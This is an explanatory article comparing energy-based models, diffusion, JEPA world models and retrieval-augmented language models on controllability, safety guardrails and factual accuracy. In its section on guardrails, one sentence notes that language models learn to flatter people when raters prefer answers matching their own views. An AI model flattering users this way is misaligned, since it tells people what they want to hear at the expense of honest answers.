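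These results show that developers can make diffusion models more controllable, but not that diffusion models are more controllable than autoregressive ones. Developers can also constrain an autoregressive model by blocking any token that would break a required format, or by generating several answers and rejecting the bad ones. On IFEval, the diffusion model LLaDA2.1-mini followed 83.2% of prompts exactly, compared with 76.2% for the autoregressive model Ling-mini-2.0 and 84.3% for Qwen3-8B, which is also autoregressive. When developers guide a diffusion model with the primal-dual method, meeting a requirement more reliably means moving the text further from what the model would otherwise write, and a setting determines how far it may move.

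## Trials of energy-based models

Energy-based models are built around scoring, whereas the primal-dual method adds scoring to a diffusion model trained only to match text. LeCun has worked on energy-based models for about twenty years, and much of his promise of controllable AI depends on them.

### Answering by minimising an energy

An energy function *E*(*x*, *y*) takes a prompt *x* and a candidate answer *y* and returns a single number, which is low when the two fit together. The system answers with the candidate that has the lowest energy:

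$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y E(x, y)$$

Energies can also be turned into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{-E(x,y')}$$

This is the softmax applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. The normalising sum *Z* has one term for every possible answer. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens, so no computer can calculate *Z*. Comparing two answers doesn't require *Z*, because it cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. If one answer's energy is lower by 1, that answer is *e* (about 2.7) times as likely.

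The program still has to find a good answer among the candidates. It can change part of an answer at random, keep the change if the energy falls, and occasionally keep it if the energy rises, so that the search doesn't get stuck. Or it can compute the gradient, the direction in which the energy rises fastest, and take a small step the opposite way. A word can't be changed in small steps, so systems that use gradients adjust lists of numbers and then convert them into words.

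### Adding a requirement

The appeal for control is that a developer can add a requirement as another energy term without retraining the original model. Suppose a user wants a suggestion for dinner that is vegetarian and served hot, and a text model considers only four two-word dishes. Taking −log *p* as the text model's energy, and adding 10 for each requirement a dish fails, gives:

| Dish | Text model's probability | Text energy | Vegetarian term | Hot term | Total |
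|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roast chicken | 0.54 | 0.62 | 10 | 0 | 10.62 |
| roast peppers | 0.06 | 2.81 | 0 | 0 | 2.81 |
| lentil soup | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| lentil salad | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 | 10 | 12.30 |

Lentil soup has the lowest total. If the program samples in proportion to probability instead, it suggests lentil soup 83% of the time (0.30/0.36) and roast peppers 17%.

An autoregressive model has to choose "roast" or "lentil" first, and neither word breaks a requirement. The text model gives "roast" a probability of 0.60 and "lentil" 0.40. To choose well, it also has to account for how many of the dishes it would complete from each word are both vegetarian and hot, which is only 10% for "roast" and 75% for "lentil". Multiplying these percentages by the word probabilities gives 0.06 and 0.30, which are 17% and 83% of their total, as before.

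A cruder program might block each word that breaks a requirement only when that word comes up. It would start with "roast" 60% of the time and, with "chicken" blocked, continue with "peppers". Every suggestion would be acceptable, but 60% of them would be roast peppers, which should come up 17% of the time. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe the same problem when developers combine two autoregressive models token by token. In a longer text, an early word might leave no acceptable way to continue.

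Separate terms also reduce the number of combinations that training must cover. A request with five attributes and four possible values for each has 1,024 combinations, but only 20 individual conditions to learn. Dai and Du show faces generated by combining energies that were each trained on one attribute. This evidence comes from images, where the method has had more success than in text.

They also list practical problems. Separately trained energies have no common scale, so someone has to choose their weights. If the penalty in the dinner example were 0.5 instead of 10, roast chicken would total 1.12 and beat the soup. Each term must also be accurate for answers that satisfy all the requirements, even though such answers may be rare in its training data. Those answers may also be hard to find.

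Adding a term therefore doesn't guarantee that the output will comply, though it gives developers a clear place to state what they want. Some terms are also easier to write than others. A program can look up whether chicken is meat, but a term that penalises wrong birthdays needs a source of correct ones.

### Lookahead inside next-token scores

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, proved that an autoregressive model can represent exactly the same distribution over answers as an energy-based one. Their construction adds a lookahead term to each next-token score. Write *r* for the immediate reward of adding token *y* to the text so far, *s*. The reward is a negative energy, so higher is better. The required score is

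$$q(s, y) = r(s, y) + \log \sum_{y'} e^{q(s+y,\,y')}$$

The second term is the log of the sum of the exponentiated scores at the next step. Each of those scores includes the same kind of term for the step after it, and so on until the end of the answer, where the term disappears. In the dinner example, all the reward can come with the last word. The exponentiated scores add up to 0.06 after "roast" and 0.30 after "lentil", ignoring the tiny contributions of the two unacceptable dishes. The logs of these sums, −2.81 and −1.20, are the right scores for the first word. A softmax turns them into probabilities of 17% and 83%, so the model can write from left to right and still account for later words.

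Blondel and colleagues also proved that autoregressive and energy-based models reach the same minimum loss if they train on the same examples and are flexible enough. They checked this with artificial languages small enough to compute *Z* exactly. Both models ended at the same loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training.

The result suggests that left-to-right models can look ahead. But like the chain rule, it shows only that suitable scores exist, not that training will find them. Blondel and colleagues attribute the failures in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task to the difficulty of minimizing the next-token objective, rather than to the objective itself. That distinction may not help a developer whose model has learned the wrong shortcut.

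They also bound the error that approximate scores can cause. If every score is within 0.001 of the ideal, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, is at most 0.2 for answers of 100 tokens and 2 for answers of 1,000. The bound grows with length, so it doesn't rule out the accumulation of errors that LeCun describes.

The remaining difference between the designs is where they do the computation needed for lookahead. Converting an autoregressive model into an energy-based one takes computation proportional to the length of the answer. The exact conversion in the other direction takes computation that grows exponentially with length, because it sums over every possible continuation. Training on examples avoids the explicit conversion, but the network must learn to estimate those sums from the text so far. Dai and Du point out that the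 sums can be very complicated even when the energy is simple. For example, the rules of sudoku fit in a sentence, but working out whether a half-filled grid can be completed may take a long search. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) repeats an earlier warning that an autoregressive model distilled from an energy-based one may have to be much slower or much larger.

Energy-based models avoid estimating these sums but must search for each answer, and the search may stop at a poor one. They are also hard to train. One approach lowers the energy of correct answers and raises that of wrong ones, but the number of wrong answers grows exponentially with length. Dai and Du consider text the best setting for autoregressive models, because it has a natural order and transformers are flexible enough to approximate the sums well.

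Ordinary chatbots already use part of the energy-based approach. The usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with an original model *p*₀ and a reward *R*. Ideally, the trained model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a probability proportional to *p*₀(*y* | *x*) × *e*^*R*(*x*, *y*), which is an energy-based model with one term for the original model and one for the reward. Post-training adjusts the next-token scores to approximate this combination, so the chatbot doesn't need to search among possible answers for each prompt. However, a new reward requires more training, although a user can often state a new requirement in the prompt instead.

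The energy view can also help find errors in existing models. Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, compare the score of the token the model has just chosen with the log-sum of the scores at the next step. In theory, the two values should match. They call the mismatch *spilled energy* and found that it correlates with factual errors. On nine benchmarks, with models including LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma, it detected hallucinations competitively without a trained probe. The theory alone doesn't explain why this works, since adding the same number to every score at one step changes the mismatch but none of the model's probabilities.

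### Language models with an energy

Researchers have trained several language models with energies, but mostly to choose the next token rather than to judge a whole answer. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, built models (EBTs) that generate each token as follows:

1. The model starts with a random guess at the next-token distribution.
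2. The network gives the context and the guess an energy.
3. The program computes the gradient and adjusts the guess to lower the energy.
4. It repeats this for several steps, then uses the final distribution to choose the token.

Training runs the same steps and then adjusts the network so that the final guess gives a higher probability to the real next token. This avoids generating huge numbers of wrong answers but requires computing gradients of gradients.

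Gladstone and colleagues trained energy-based transformers (EBTs) with up to 800 million parameters on text from RedPajamaV2, a web corpus. As they increased the data, batch size and other resources, EBTs improved up to 35% faster than standard transformers. Taking extra steps when answering improved EBTs' performance by as much as 29% on text unlike the training data. Standard transformers can't take these extra steps, and the models in this study were too small to benefit from written reasoning, so the comparison leaves out the main way current language models use extra computation.

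The results are given as perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 30 equally likely tokens. In one comparison, an EBT had a slightly worse perplexity than a transformer on its training corpus, 33.4 against 31.4, but did better on three of four other datasets. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, it scored 43.3 against 49.6. These figures measure how well each model predicted the text of the problems and answers, not how many problems it solved. Gladstone and colleagues did not measure how often either model stated falsehoods. An EBT's energy stays higher on words that are hard to predict, such as "fox", than on words such as "the", but a common false belief can be easy to predict and so may also have low energy.

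According to *Transformers Energized*, an article about the study, EBTs also needed about ten times as much training computation as transformers to reach the same perplexity, and improved only 3% faster as computation increased. If both trends followed power laws, computation would have to increase more than 10³⁰-fold before EBTs caught up. Their advantage was much larger when data increased, so they might be more useful if developers ran out of text before computing power.

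A later test casts doubt on how well the energy identifies good predictions. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) took a trained EBT with 45 million parameters and generated eight candidate sets of predictions for 33,000 documents. Choosing the set with the lowest total energy reduced perplexity from 44.189 to 44.180, or 0.02%. Averaging the eight sets reduced it by 0.09%. Gladstone and colleagues reported gains of 10% to 14% from choosing the lowest-energy candidate in their longer-trained models. They chose a candidate separately for each token, while the later test chose a whole set of predictions at once. Their models also benefited most from extra computation on unfamiliar text, while the later test used text from the same corpus as the training data. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

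NRGPT, a model developed mainly at IBM (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, *NRGPT*, 2025), stays closer to an ordinary transformer. It still predicts the next token, but its layers are repeated steps on an energy landscape, each using the same block of weights. It worked on Shakespeare's plays, nested arithmetic problems called ListOps and the web corpus OpenWebText. Dehmamy and colleagues proved conditions under which every step eventually lowers the energy, but found that meeting them doesn't necessarily give the best model. Strict minimisation may therefore matter less to performance than the energy-based argument suggests.

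The largest of these trials is OpenEBFM, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 268 million to 1.03 billion parameters on up to 10 billion tokens. Each model is a transformer with two output layers. The first computes an energy for the context paired with a vector, which starts out random, and the program adjusts the vector to lower that energy. The second uses the adjusted vector to predict the next token. In the published settings, the program makes only one adjustment per token, so the method is closer to an extra stage of processing than to a search.

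OpenEBFM nevertheless beat ordinary GPT-style models trained on the same number of tokens. These are the results for the largest models on three training corpora:

| Training text | Average accuracy on 19 tests, GPT → OpenEBFM | Wikidata questions, GPT → OpenEBFM |
|---|---|---|
| ClimbMix | 36.1% → 40.3% | 37.0% → 47.7% |
| DCLM | 39.8% → 44.7% | 44.0% → 54.3% |
| FineWeb | 39.5% → 43.9% | 45.4% → 50.5% |

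The scores on the Wikidata questions are the most relevant result from these trials because the questions test factual knowledge. They suggest the energy-based model learned more facts from the same text, but they don't show abstentions separately. Nearly all the GPT scores are multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be with samples of 500 questions, while many OpenEBFM scores are not. The two models may therefore have answered different sets of questions, although sampling error alone is unlikely to produce a gap of ten points.

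OpenEBFM also needs more computation to train on the same number of tokens, because it processes a sequence twice as long and has to compute an extra gradient. An ordinary model with the same computing budget could therefore be larger or train for longer. OpenEBFM's advantage was much smaller in predicting text. After one pass through OpenWebText, it needed 0.93 bits per byte of new text from that corpus, compared with 0.94 for GPT. A masked diffusion model needed 1.17 after two passes, though that figure is only an upper limit.

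Pu and colleagues could not easily scale their models beyond a billion parameters, because existing software doesn't split a model across several chips when training needs gradients of gradients. They leave generating whole blocks of text under one energy to future work, and expect it to make output safer and more controllable.

EBTs, NRGPT and OpenEBFM change how the network computes the next-token distribution, but they still generate text one token at a time, so LeCun's formula for accumulating errors would apply to them as much as to other autoregressive models. Their main experiments also did not test the promised form of control, in which a developer adds a new requirement to a trained language model as another energy term. Any gain in accuracy is therefore evidence for a different network or training method, not for abandoning autoregressive generation.

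*Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) used the idea to train ordinary language models. To address exposure bias, the method has the model write continuations, then adjusts it until certain statistics of these match those of reference texts. The method matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, but needed no reward or checker. If the result holds at larger scales, developers could get some of the benefit of judging whole sequences without changing how their models generate text.

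### Kona and the sudoku test

Kona, a model from the company Logical Intelligence, works on whole solutions. LeCun, who chairs the company's technical research board, said in a January 2026 company press release that "true reasoning should be formulated as an optimization problem" and called the company the first to turn energy-based reasoning into products.

The company's main public evidence comes from sudoku, a puzzle in which every row, column and 3×3 box of a 9×9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9. A simple energy would count the repeated digits, giving zero for a solved grid, but Kona learns its energy. It produces a complete grid, scores it against all the constraints together, and uses gradients to revise the parts that break them.

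Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports the results after about a week of public use. Kona solved 96.2% of hard puzzles, in 0.3 seconds on average. The language models together solved about 2%, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9%. They took up to 90 seconds before they gave a wrong grid or ran out of time. Computing time cost about $4 for Kona's nearly 13,000 solved puzzles and about $11,000 for the language models' attempts.

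Logical Intelligence did not let the language models run code, because a model could otherwise write a short program that tries digits and backtracks, which would test its coding rather than its reasoning. The restriction is fair for studying how models reason, but not for deciding which system to use. A standard sudoku program solves every valid puzzle, usually in a fraction of a second, and a language model that can write and run one has little need to solve the puzzle in words.

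The systems also differed in training. Kona learned sudoku for this test, though the company says it didn't train on solved puzzles, while the language models had no special training. Logical Intelligence concludes that neither more computation nor more sudoku practice could fix the language models' failure, but its test varied neither, so it can't support that conclusion. The test does show that the leading models of late 2025 were very poor at filling in these grids within the time allowed, even when they wrote out pages of reasoning. Newer models have since replaced them, so the 2% figure may not hold for current models.

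Kona's failures matter for LeCun's promise of control by design. If 13,000 solved puzzles are 96.2% of the total, Kona failed on about 500. Minimising a learned energy didn't always produce a valid solution, even though Sudoku has exact rules and a program can check a finished grid immediately. A company that needed a guarantee would have to add a conventional checker and a fallback for grids that fail.

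Success at sudoku is also weak evidence of factuality. A system that satisfies every constraint in a sudoku must be right, because the rules and starting digits determine the whole solution, whereas the question "When was Adam Kalai born?" does not contain the information needed to answer it. The test is better evidence for using energy-based models in scheduling, chip design or industrial control, where much of the difficulty is meeting many known constraints at once. Logical Intelligence intends Kona for such uses and announced pilot programmes with energy, manufacturing and semiconductor companies.

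### Language models inside Aleph

Logical Intelligence's other system, Aleph, writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The company's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) reports a near-perfect score for Aleph on PutnamBench, a set of hard competition problems. The company had presented an earlier score of 76% as part of a shift from language models to "language-free" ones.

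But the company describes Aleph as a layer that coordinates calls to Kona, language models and other tools, so Aleph is not itself an energy-based model. The company also calls language models "central" to the best reasoning systems because they are good at proposing explanations, code and plans, and it suggests using them to coordinate the work and translate instructions. It doesn't say how much of the proving each component did, so the PutnamBench score can't show that energy-based reasoning is better than autoregressive reasoning. Finding out would require running Aleph on the same problems with Kona switched off, and then with the language models switched off.

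## World models that plan towards objectives

LeCun's own design also minimises an energy, but one that scores predicted events instead of sentences or sudoku grids. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent that predicts what its possible actions would lead to and takes those with the best predicted result. This position paper reports no experiments. LeCun credits almost all of its ideas to earlier work, and the agent plans much as engineers have done since the 1950s using model-predictive control. The main difference is that the agent learns its world model and part of its energy function from data.

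### How the agent chooses an action

The design has six parts:

- *Perception* turns sensor readings into a representation of the current state of the world.
- The *world model* predicts the next state from the current one and a possible action.
- The *cost* gives each state a number, which is high when the state is bad. Engineers fix one part, the intrinsic cost, and training cannot alter it. The other part, the critic, learns to estimate future intrinsic costs.
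- The *actor* proposes sequences of actions and revises them to lower the total cost.
- *Short-term memory* stores states and their costs, and the critic learns from these records.
- The *configurator* prepares the other parts for a task, for example by changing the weights of different costs. LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" part and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

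In later talks, LeCun separates the task objective, which measures how far the agent is from its goal, from guardrail objectives, which are fixed cost terms meant to keep it safe. The agent searches for the actions *a* that minimise

$$\text{task}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{guardrails}(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \text{Pred}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here *s*ₜ is the state the world model predicts after *t* steps. The task cost applies to the final state, and the guardrails apply to every state on the way.

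Suppose a household robot has to carry hot coffee to a table five metres away, and a child is playing beside the direct route. The task cost is the robot's distance from the table in metres after ten seconds. A guardrail adds 100 to the total cost if the robot comes within a metre of a person.

| Plan | Predicted result | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | Reaches the table, passing 0.3 m from the child | 0 | 100 | 100 |
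| Go round the sofa | Is 2 m from the table, never near the child | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay still | Is 5 m from the table | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The robot plans a route round the sofa but carries out only the first step, then observes the room and plans again, so it can respond if the child moves. Planning this way is slow, so LeCun also proposes training a faster network to reproduce the planner's choices, which would let the agent perform familiar tasks without planning.

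### Training a world model without predicting every detail

The robot doesn't need to predict the pattern of light on the carpet. In a JEPA, the network can leave out such details because it predicts a representation of the future instead of the future image. One encoder turns an input *x*, such as a video with some parts masked, into a representation *s*ₓ. Another turns the target *y*, such as the full video, into *s*ᵧ. A predictor then estimates *s*ᵧ from *s*ₓ, and training minimises the distance between the estimate and *s*ᵧ:

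$$\text{loss} = \lVert \text{Pred}(s_x, z) - s_y \rVert$$

The optional variable *z* stands for whatever *x* leaves undecided, such as whether a car will turn left or right at a fork.

The model can reduce this loss to zero without learning anything. If both encoders output (0, 0) for every video, the predictor can achieve zero loss by always outputting (0, 0). Researchers call this failure *collapse*. A model that predicts pixels doesn't have this problem, because training can't change its target.

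One remedy makes the target encoder a slow-moving average of the other encoder and stops training from adjusting it directly. This often works, though LeCun admitted in the Harvard slides that "we don't completely understand why". Another remedy adds a loss term that penalises uninformative representations. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes one such method, VICReg, which keeps each number in the representation varying between inputs and makes the numbers as independent as possible. A newer method, SIGReg, pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution that spreads equally in every direction. Under either method, a constant output incurs a large penalty.

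### Robots that plan with V-JEPA 2

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested the design on real robot arms. They trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, using the slow-moving average to prevent collapse. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of a robot's actions.

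The user sets a goal by giving the robot a photograph of the desired result. The planner samples many possible actions, predicts where each would lead, and keeps those whose predicted representation is closest to that of the photograph. It samples again around the best ones several times before the robot moves. Assran and colleagues compared this with Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations and chooses actions without predicting their results. They tested both in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task per laboratory:

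| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These results support planning over pure imitation, though the two systems also differ in their networks and training data. A second comparison is relevant to LeCun's objection to generating every detail. Cosmos, a video-generation model, took four minutes to plan each action and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action, even though it considered ten times as many candidates, and succeeded in 80% of pick-and-place trials with the cup and 50% with the box.

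For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers did the long-range planning themselves by giving the robot two intermediate photographs, one of it grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. They also manually tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. Assran and colleagues explain that longer plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. LeCun criticizes language models for accumulating errors, and this world model has the same problem because it takes its own predictions as input.

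### Longer plans in 2026

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues at Meta (2026) reduced this problem by training world models partly on their own predictions. The models had 22 million to 8 billion parameters and were trained on data from 12 kinds of robot. When training covered only two steps of a model's own predictions, larger models were not reliably better at reaching around an obstacle, and a 300-million-parameter model beat one with a billion. With ten steps, prediction errors fell and larger models did better. In world models too, exposure bias therefore depends heavily on training, and developers can reduce it without giving up step-by-step prediction.

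Given a single photograph of the final goal, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on a real robot in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. π0.5, a model that follows written instructions, succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53%. Zholus and colleagues caution that the systems are not directly comparable, and suggest that π0.5 did badly at lifting because its training data rarely used the word "lift". They also found that prediction error falls predictably with more computation, but that their largest models are already close to the point where this improvement levels off. Further progress may need better data or training as well as larger models.

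Another approach is to plan at several timescales. LeCun's example is a trip from an office in New York to Paris. The high-level plan is to reach the airport and catch a flight, a lower-level plan covers getting a taxi, and the lowest level controls each movement. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) builds such a hierarchy from several JEPAs, each predicting further ahead than the one below. The top level plans towards the final goal, and its first predicted state becomes the goal of the next level down.

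In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot using H-JEPA reached its goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three. A comparison system with the same timescales but one representation for all of them did about half as well as the three-level model. The higher levels kept the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. Discarding such details seems to help because distance in the remaining representation is a better guide to progress through the maze.

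Adding levels did not always help. A fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%, and a three-level model did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the short recordings left too little training data. *WARP-JEPA* (2026), which speeds up planning with these models, warns that errors from a poor high-level subgoal propagate to the levels below.

H-JEPA also showed a subtler kind of collapse on real robot videos filmed in many different rooms. SIGReg kept the representations varied, but they mostly captured the room, which is easy to predict, and left out the robot, and planning performance was zero. Zhang, Terver and colleagues fixed this by also training the network to infer which action connects two successive states. They scored the resulting plans against recordings of human operators and have not yet tested them on a physical robot.

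### What AMI Labs is building

All five H-JEPA researchers list AMI Labs as an affiliation, so H-JEPA is one of the clearest examples of the company's own research. AMI's staff did most of their earlier work at previous employers, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026). The article also counts RoboJEPA as AMI research, but according to the paper, the work took place at Meta. Mahmoud Assran, one of RoboJEPA's senior researchers, has since joined AMI. Other papers from the same week in October apply JEPA to financial data and self-driving cars.

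In the Brown lecture, LeCun said that AMI is developing world models for any kind of data, and agents that use them to plan, remember and take on new tasks without being trained for them. The intended customers include manufacturers, airlines, hospitals and banks. For example, a world model could learn to predict the behaviour of an Airbus A380 from its 25,000 sensors. AMI's health-care partner is Nabla, which makes an AI assistant for clinicians. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* also lists factory and surgical robots as possible uses.

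Most of these uses don't compete with chatbots. At a conference in July 2026, LeCun called language models "completely useless, essentially" for data such as industrial video (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026).

### Whether guardrails make a system safe by design

LeCun's argument for safety by design starts from the limits of fine-tuning. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that developers can fine-tune a language model for common questions, but there will always be unusual ones the training didn't cover. A guardrail applies to every plan the agent considers, including plans for situations nobody foresaw. According to Brown University, LeCun also says that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". The lecture slides describe agents based on language models as working this way. This description overstates the difference, since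 a language model can write out the likely results of an action before taking it, though its predictions may be wrong.

A guardrail can fail even if the agent minimises its costs perfectly. In the coffee example, the guardrail protects people but not the cat, because it has no term for cats. The penalty could also be too small to matter, as in the dinner example. Broader goals are even harder to specify. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests that an agent could find human praise rewarding, but such an agent might learn to flatter people, as language models do when raters prefer answers that match their own views.

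The world model can also wrongly predict that the child will walk away, in which case the direct route appears safe and the guardrail has no effect. Results from H-JEPA suggest how this might happen. In one of its simulated environments, an object moved independently and sometimes jumped to a random place. The higher levels of the model largely failed to track the object because they couldn't predict where it would be. A running child is similarly hard to predict, and a guardrail can't protect a child who is missing from the representation.

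LeCun's published proposals answer some of these objections. Guardrails would operate at every level of the hierarchy, so a lower level could still react to the child, though perhaps too late to choose a different route. The agent could also plan for the worst case. Suppose the child is well clear of the direct route but has a 1% chance of running across it. The average guardrail cost of going straight is 1, which is less than the 2 for going round the sofa. A worst-case planner would use the full cost of 100 and take the longer route. But it can consider only the futures its world model predicts, and if every route carries some small risk, it will stay still instead of delivering the coffee.

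LeCun also expects future systems to predict how reliable their own predictions are. That would help if the agent avoided actions with uncertain results. In the conversation with Manyika, however, he recommends that the agent take such actions out of curiosity, observe the results and correct its model. This is a sensible way to learn about gravity by dropping toys, but not a sensible way for a robot to learn how close it can safely pass to a child.

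LeCun's answer to badly specified costs is weaker. He argues that writing an objective is easier than programming every behaviour, and that fixing the intrinsic cost prevents it from drifting during training. Both points are reasonable, but a fixed cost also preserves any mistakes its designers made, and its meaning can still change if the encoder that supplies its input continues to learn.

The robot experiments provide little evidence either way, because the planning objectives in V-JEPA 2, H-JEPA and RoboJEPA measure only the distance to a goal and contain no guardrail terms, although V-JEPA 2 limits each movement to about 13 centimetres. A direct test would add a guardrail, put people or fragile objects in the robot's way, and compare how often the robot and a fine-tuned model broke the rule. Until someone runs such a test, "controllable and safe by design" describes only where developers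 would write the safety rules, and how reliably a system would follow them remains unknown.

### Names, dates and citations

The robot and maze experiments measured movement, not factuality. Assran and colleagues came closer to testing factuality when they connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model. The combined system, with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest and 76.9% on TempCompass, two benchmarks made up of questions about the content of videos. The language model generated the answers, so these scores are evidence that the encoder represents video well, but not that a JEPA can recall facts about the world.

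Another test measured how well V-JEPA 2 could predict what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. A classifier trained on labelled examples chose from fixed lists of 97 verbs and 300 nouns. In one failure, it made a plausible but false prediction, as a language model does when it invents a birthday. It predicted that the person would put down a package of spices, but the package contained tea.

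Two variants from 2025 extend JEPA to language. LLM-JEPA trains an ordinary language model with an added JEPA loss, which teaches it to predict the representation of one version of a text, such as a program's code, from that of another, such as a description of the program. The model still generates text from left to right, so any improvement comes from the training objective. VL-JEPA predicts a representation of the answer to a question about an image or video, and a small decoder turns it into words when needed. This changes how the system arrives at an answer, but the decoder is unlikely to correct a factual error in the predicted representation, such as a wrong date.

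A world model trained on video can learn that unsupported cups fall, because millions of videos show objects falling. No such visible pattern reveals Adam Kalai's birthday, so the system would need text, speech or a database to learn it. JEPA's main advantage is that its encoder can drop details the predictor cannot predict, but this might be a disadvantage here because a birthday is such a detail. SIGReg and similar methods push the encoder to keep information, but they don't specify which information, as the videos of robots in different rooms showed.

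LeCun acknowledges in his 2022 paper that with JEPA "we lose the ability to generate outputs", so a system that answers questions would also need a component to write the answers. The Brown slides list "factual" memory among the things AMI's agents should have but don't describe how it would work. If that memory stored names, dates and citations, the answers would depend on its contents and how reliably the system looked them up. Developers can also give an autoregressive model this kind of memory.

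## Autoregressive models with search, memory and checkers

The remaining remedy keeps left-to-right generation and adds search, memory or checkers. In a list of opinions from February 2023, LeCun warned that connecting language models to search engines would be far from trivial. A listener's notes from that May, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern*, include the more hopeful remark that a planner on top of a language model, or written-out reasoning, can solve the problem, though it is unclear whether this was LeCun's view or the listener's.

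### Searching before answering

A typical retrieval system works as follows:

1. A program splits a collection of documents into short passages and indexes them.
2. When a user asks a question, the program scores the passages. BM25, a common method, favours passages that contain the question's words, especially rare ones.
3. The program puts the best few passages into the prompt with the question.
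4. The model writes its answer one token at a time, as usual.

If one of the passages gives Adam Kalai's birthday, the model only has to copy it, even if the date rarely appeared in the training text.

In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added four 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to each prompt given to a small model with 360 million parameters, without changing the network. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, the share of correct answers rose from 1.3% to 15.3%. On PopQA questions about obscure subjects, it rose from 18.9% to 33.9%. On T-REx, where the model completes a short factual statement, it rose from 50.5% to 86.4%.

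Search was easy to connect because it needed no new training, but reliable answers were harder to get, with the model still failing on 85% of the SimpleQA questions. The gains must come from the passages added to the prompt, because the network was the same with and without them. The tests mostly concern the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, which favours a system that searches it. Leading commercial models already store far more facts and probably use passages better, so their gains could be quite different.

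Retrieval can also help less with long answers than with short ones. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, added Wikipedia articles to the prompts of a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Its score on T-REx rose from 28% to 76%, but the share of supported statements in its biographies rose only from 15% to 20%. They observed that irrelevant passages can distract small models. A single search before the model writes may also miss many of the facts a biography needs.

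Even a model that reads its sources perfectly depends on their accuracy. If it relies on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, it will name the wrong holder of any office that has since changed hands, and transformers readily repeat falsehoods in their context. Citations help readers find such errors only if the cited source supports the claim. For example, a program can confirm that a cited court judgment exists without establishing that the court decided the point in question.

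### Moving facts out of the weights

An ordinary model with retrieval added still has memorised facts in its weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues instead trained models to look facts up. They call the design a large memory language model, and later work calls it a *limited* memory language model. They converted Wikipedia into 54.6 million entries, such as "Napoleon, birth date → 15 August 1769", and inserted a lookup before each of these facts in the training text. The training loss excluded the tokens of the fact, so the model learned to look up Napoleon's birth date but was under little pressure to memorise it. When the trained model writes a query, a program finds the closest entry and inserts its value into the text.

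This model has 382 million parameters, and 31.9% of the statements in its biographies were supported, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%. Switching off the database lowered the score from 31.9% to 12.8%, so the improvement depended on the lookups.

Feldman and colleagues' Co-LMLM makes the lookup more flexible. The model doesn't write a query in words. When it needs a fact, it produces a marker, and the program uses the hidden state at that point to search about 240 million snippets from Wikipedia. These are the percentages of correct answers for models with 360 million parameters:

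| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary model with retrieved passages | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with retrieved passages | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |
| Co-LMLM with its store off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 |

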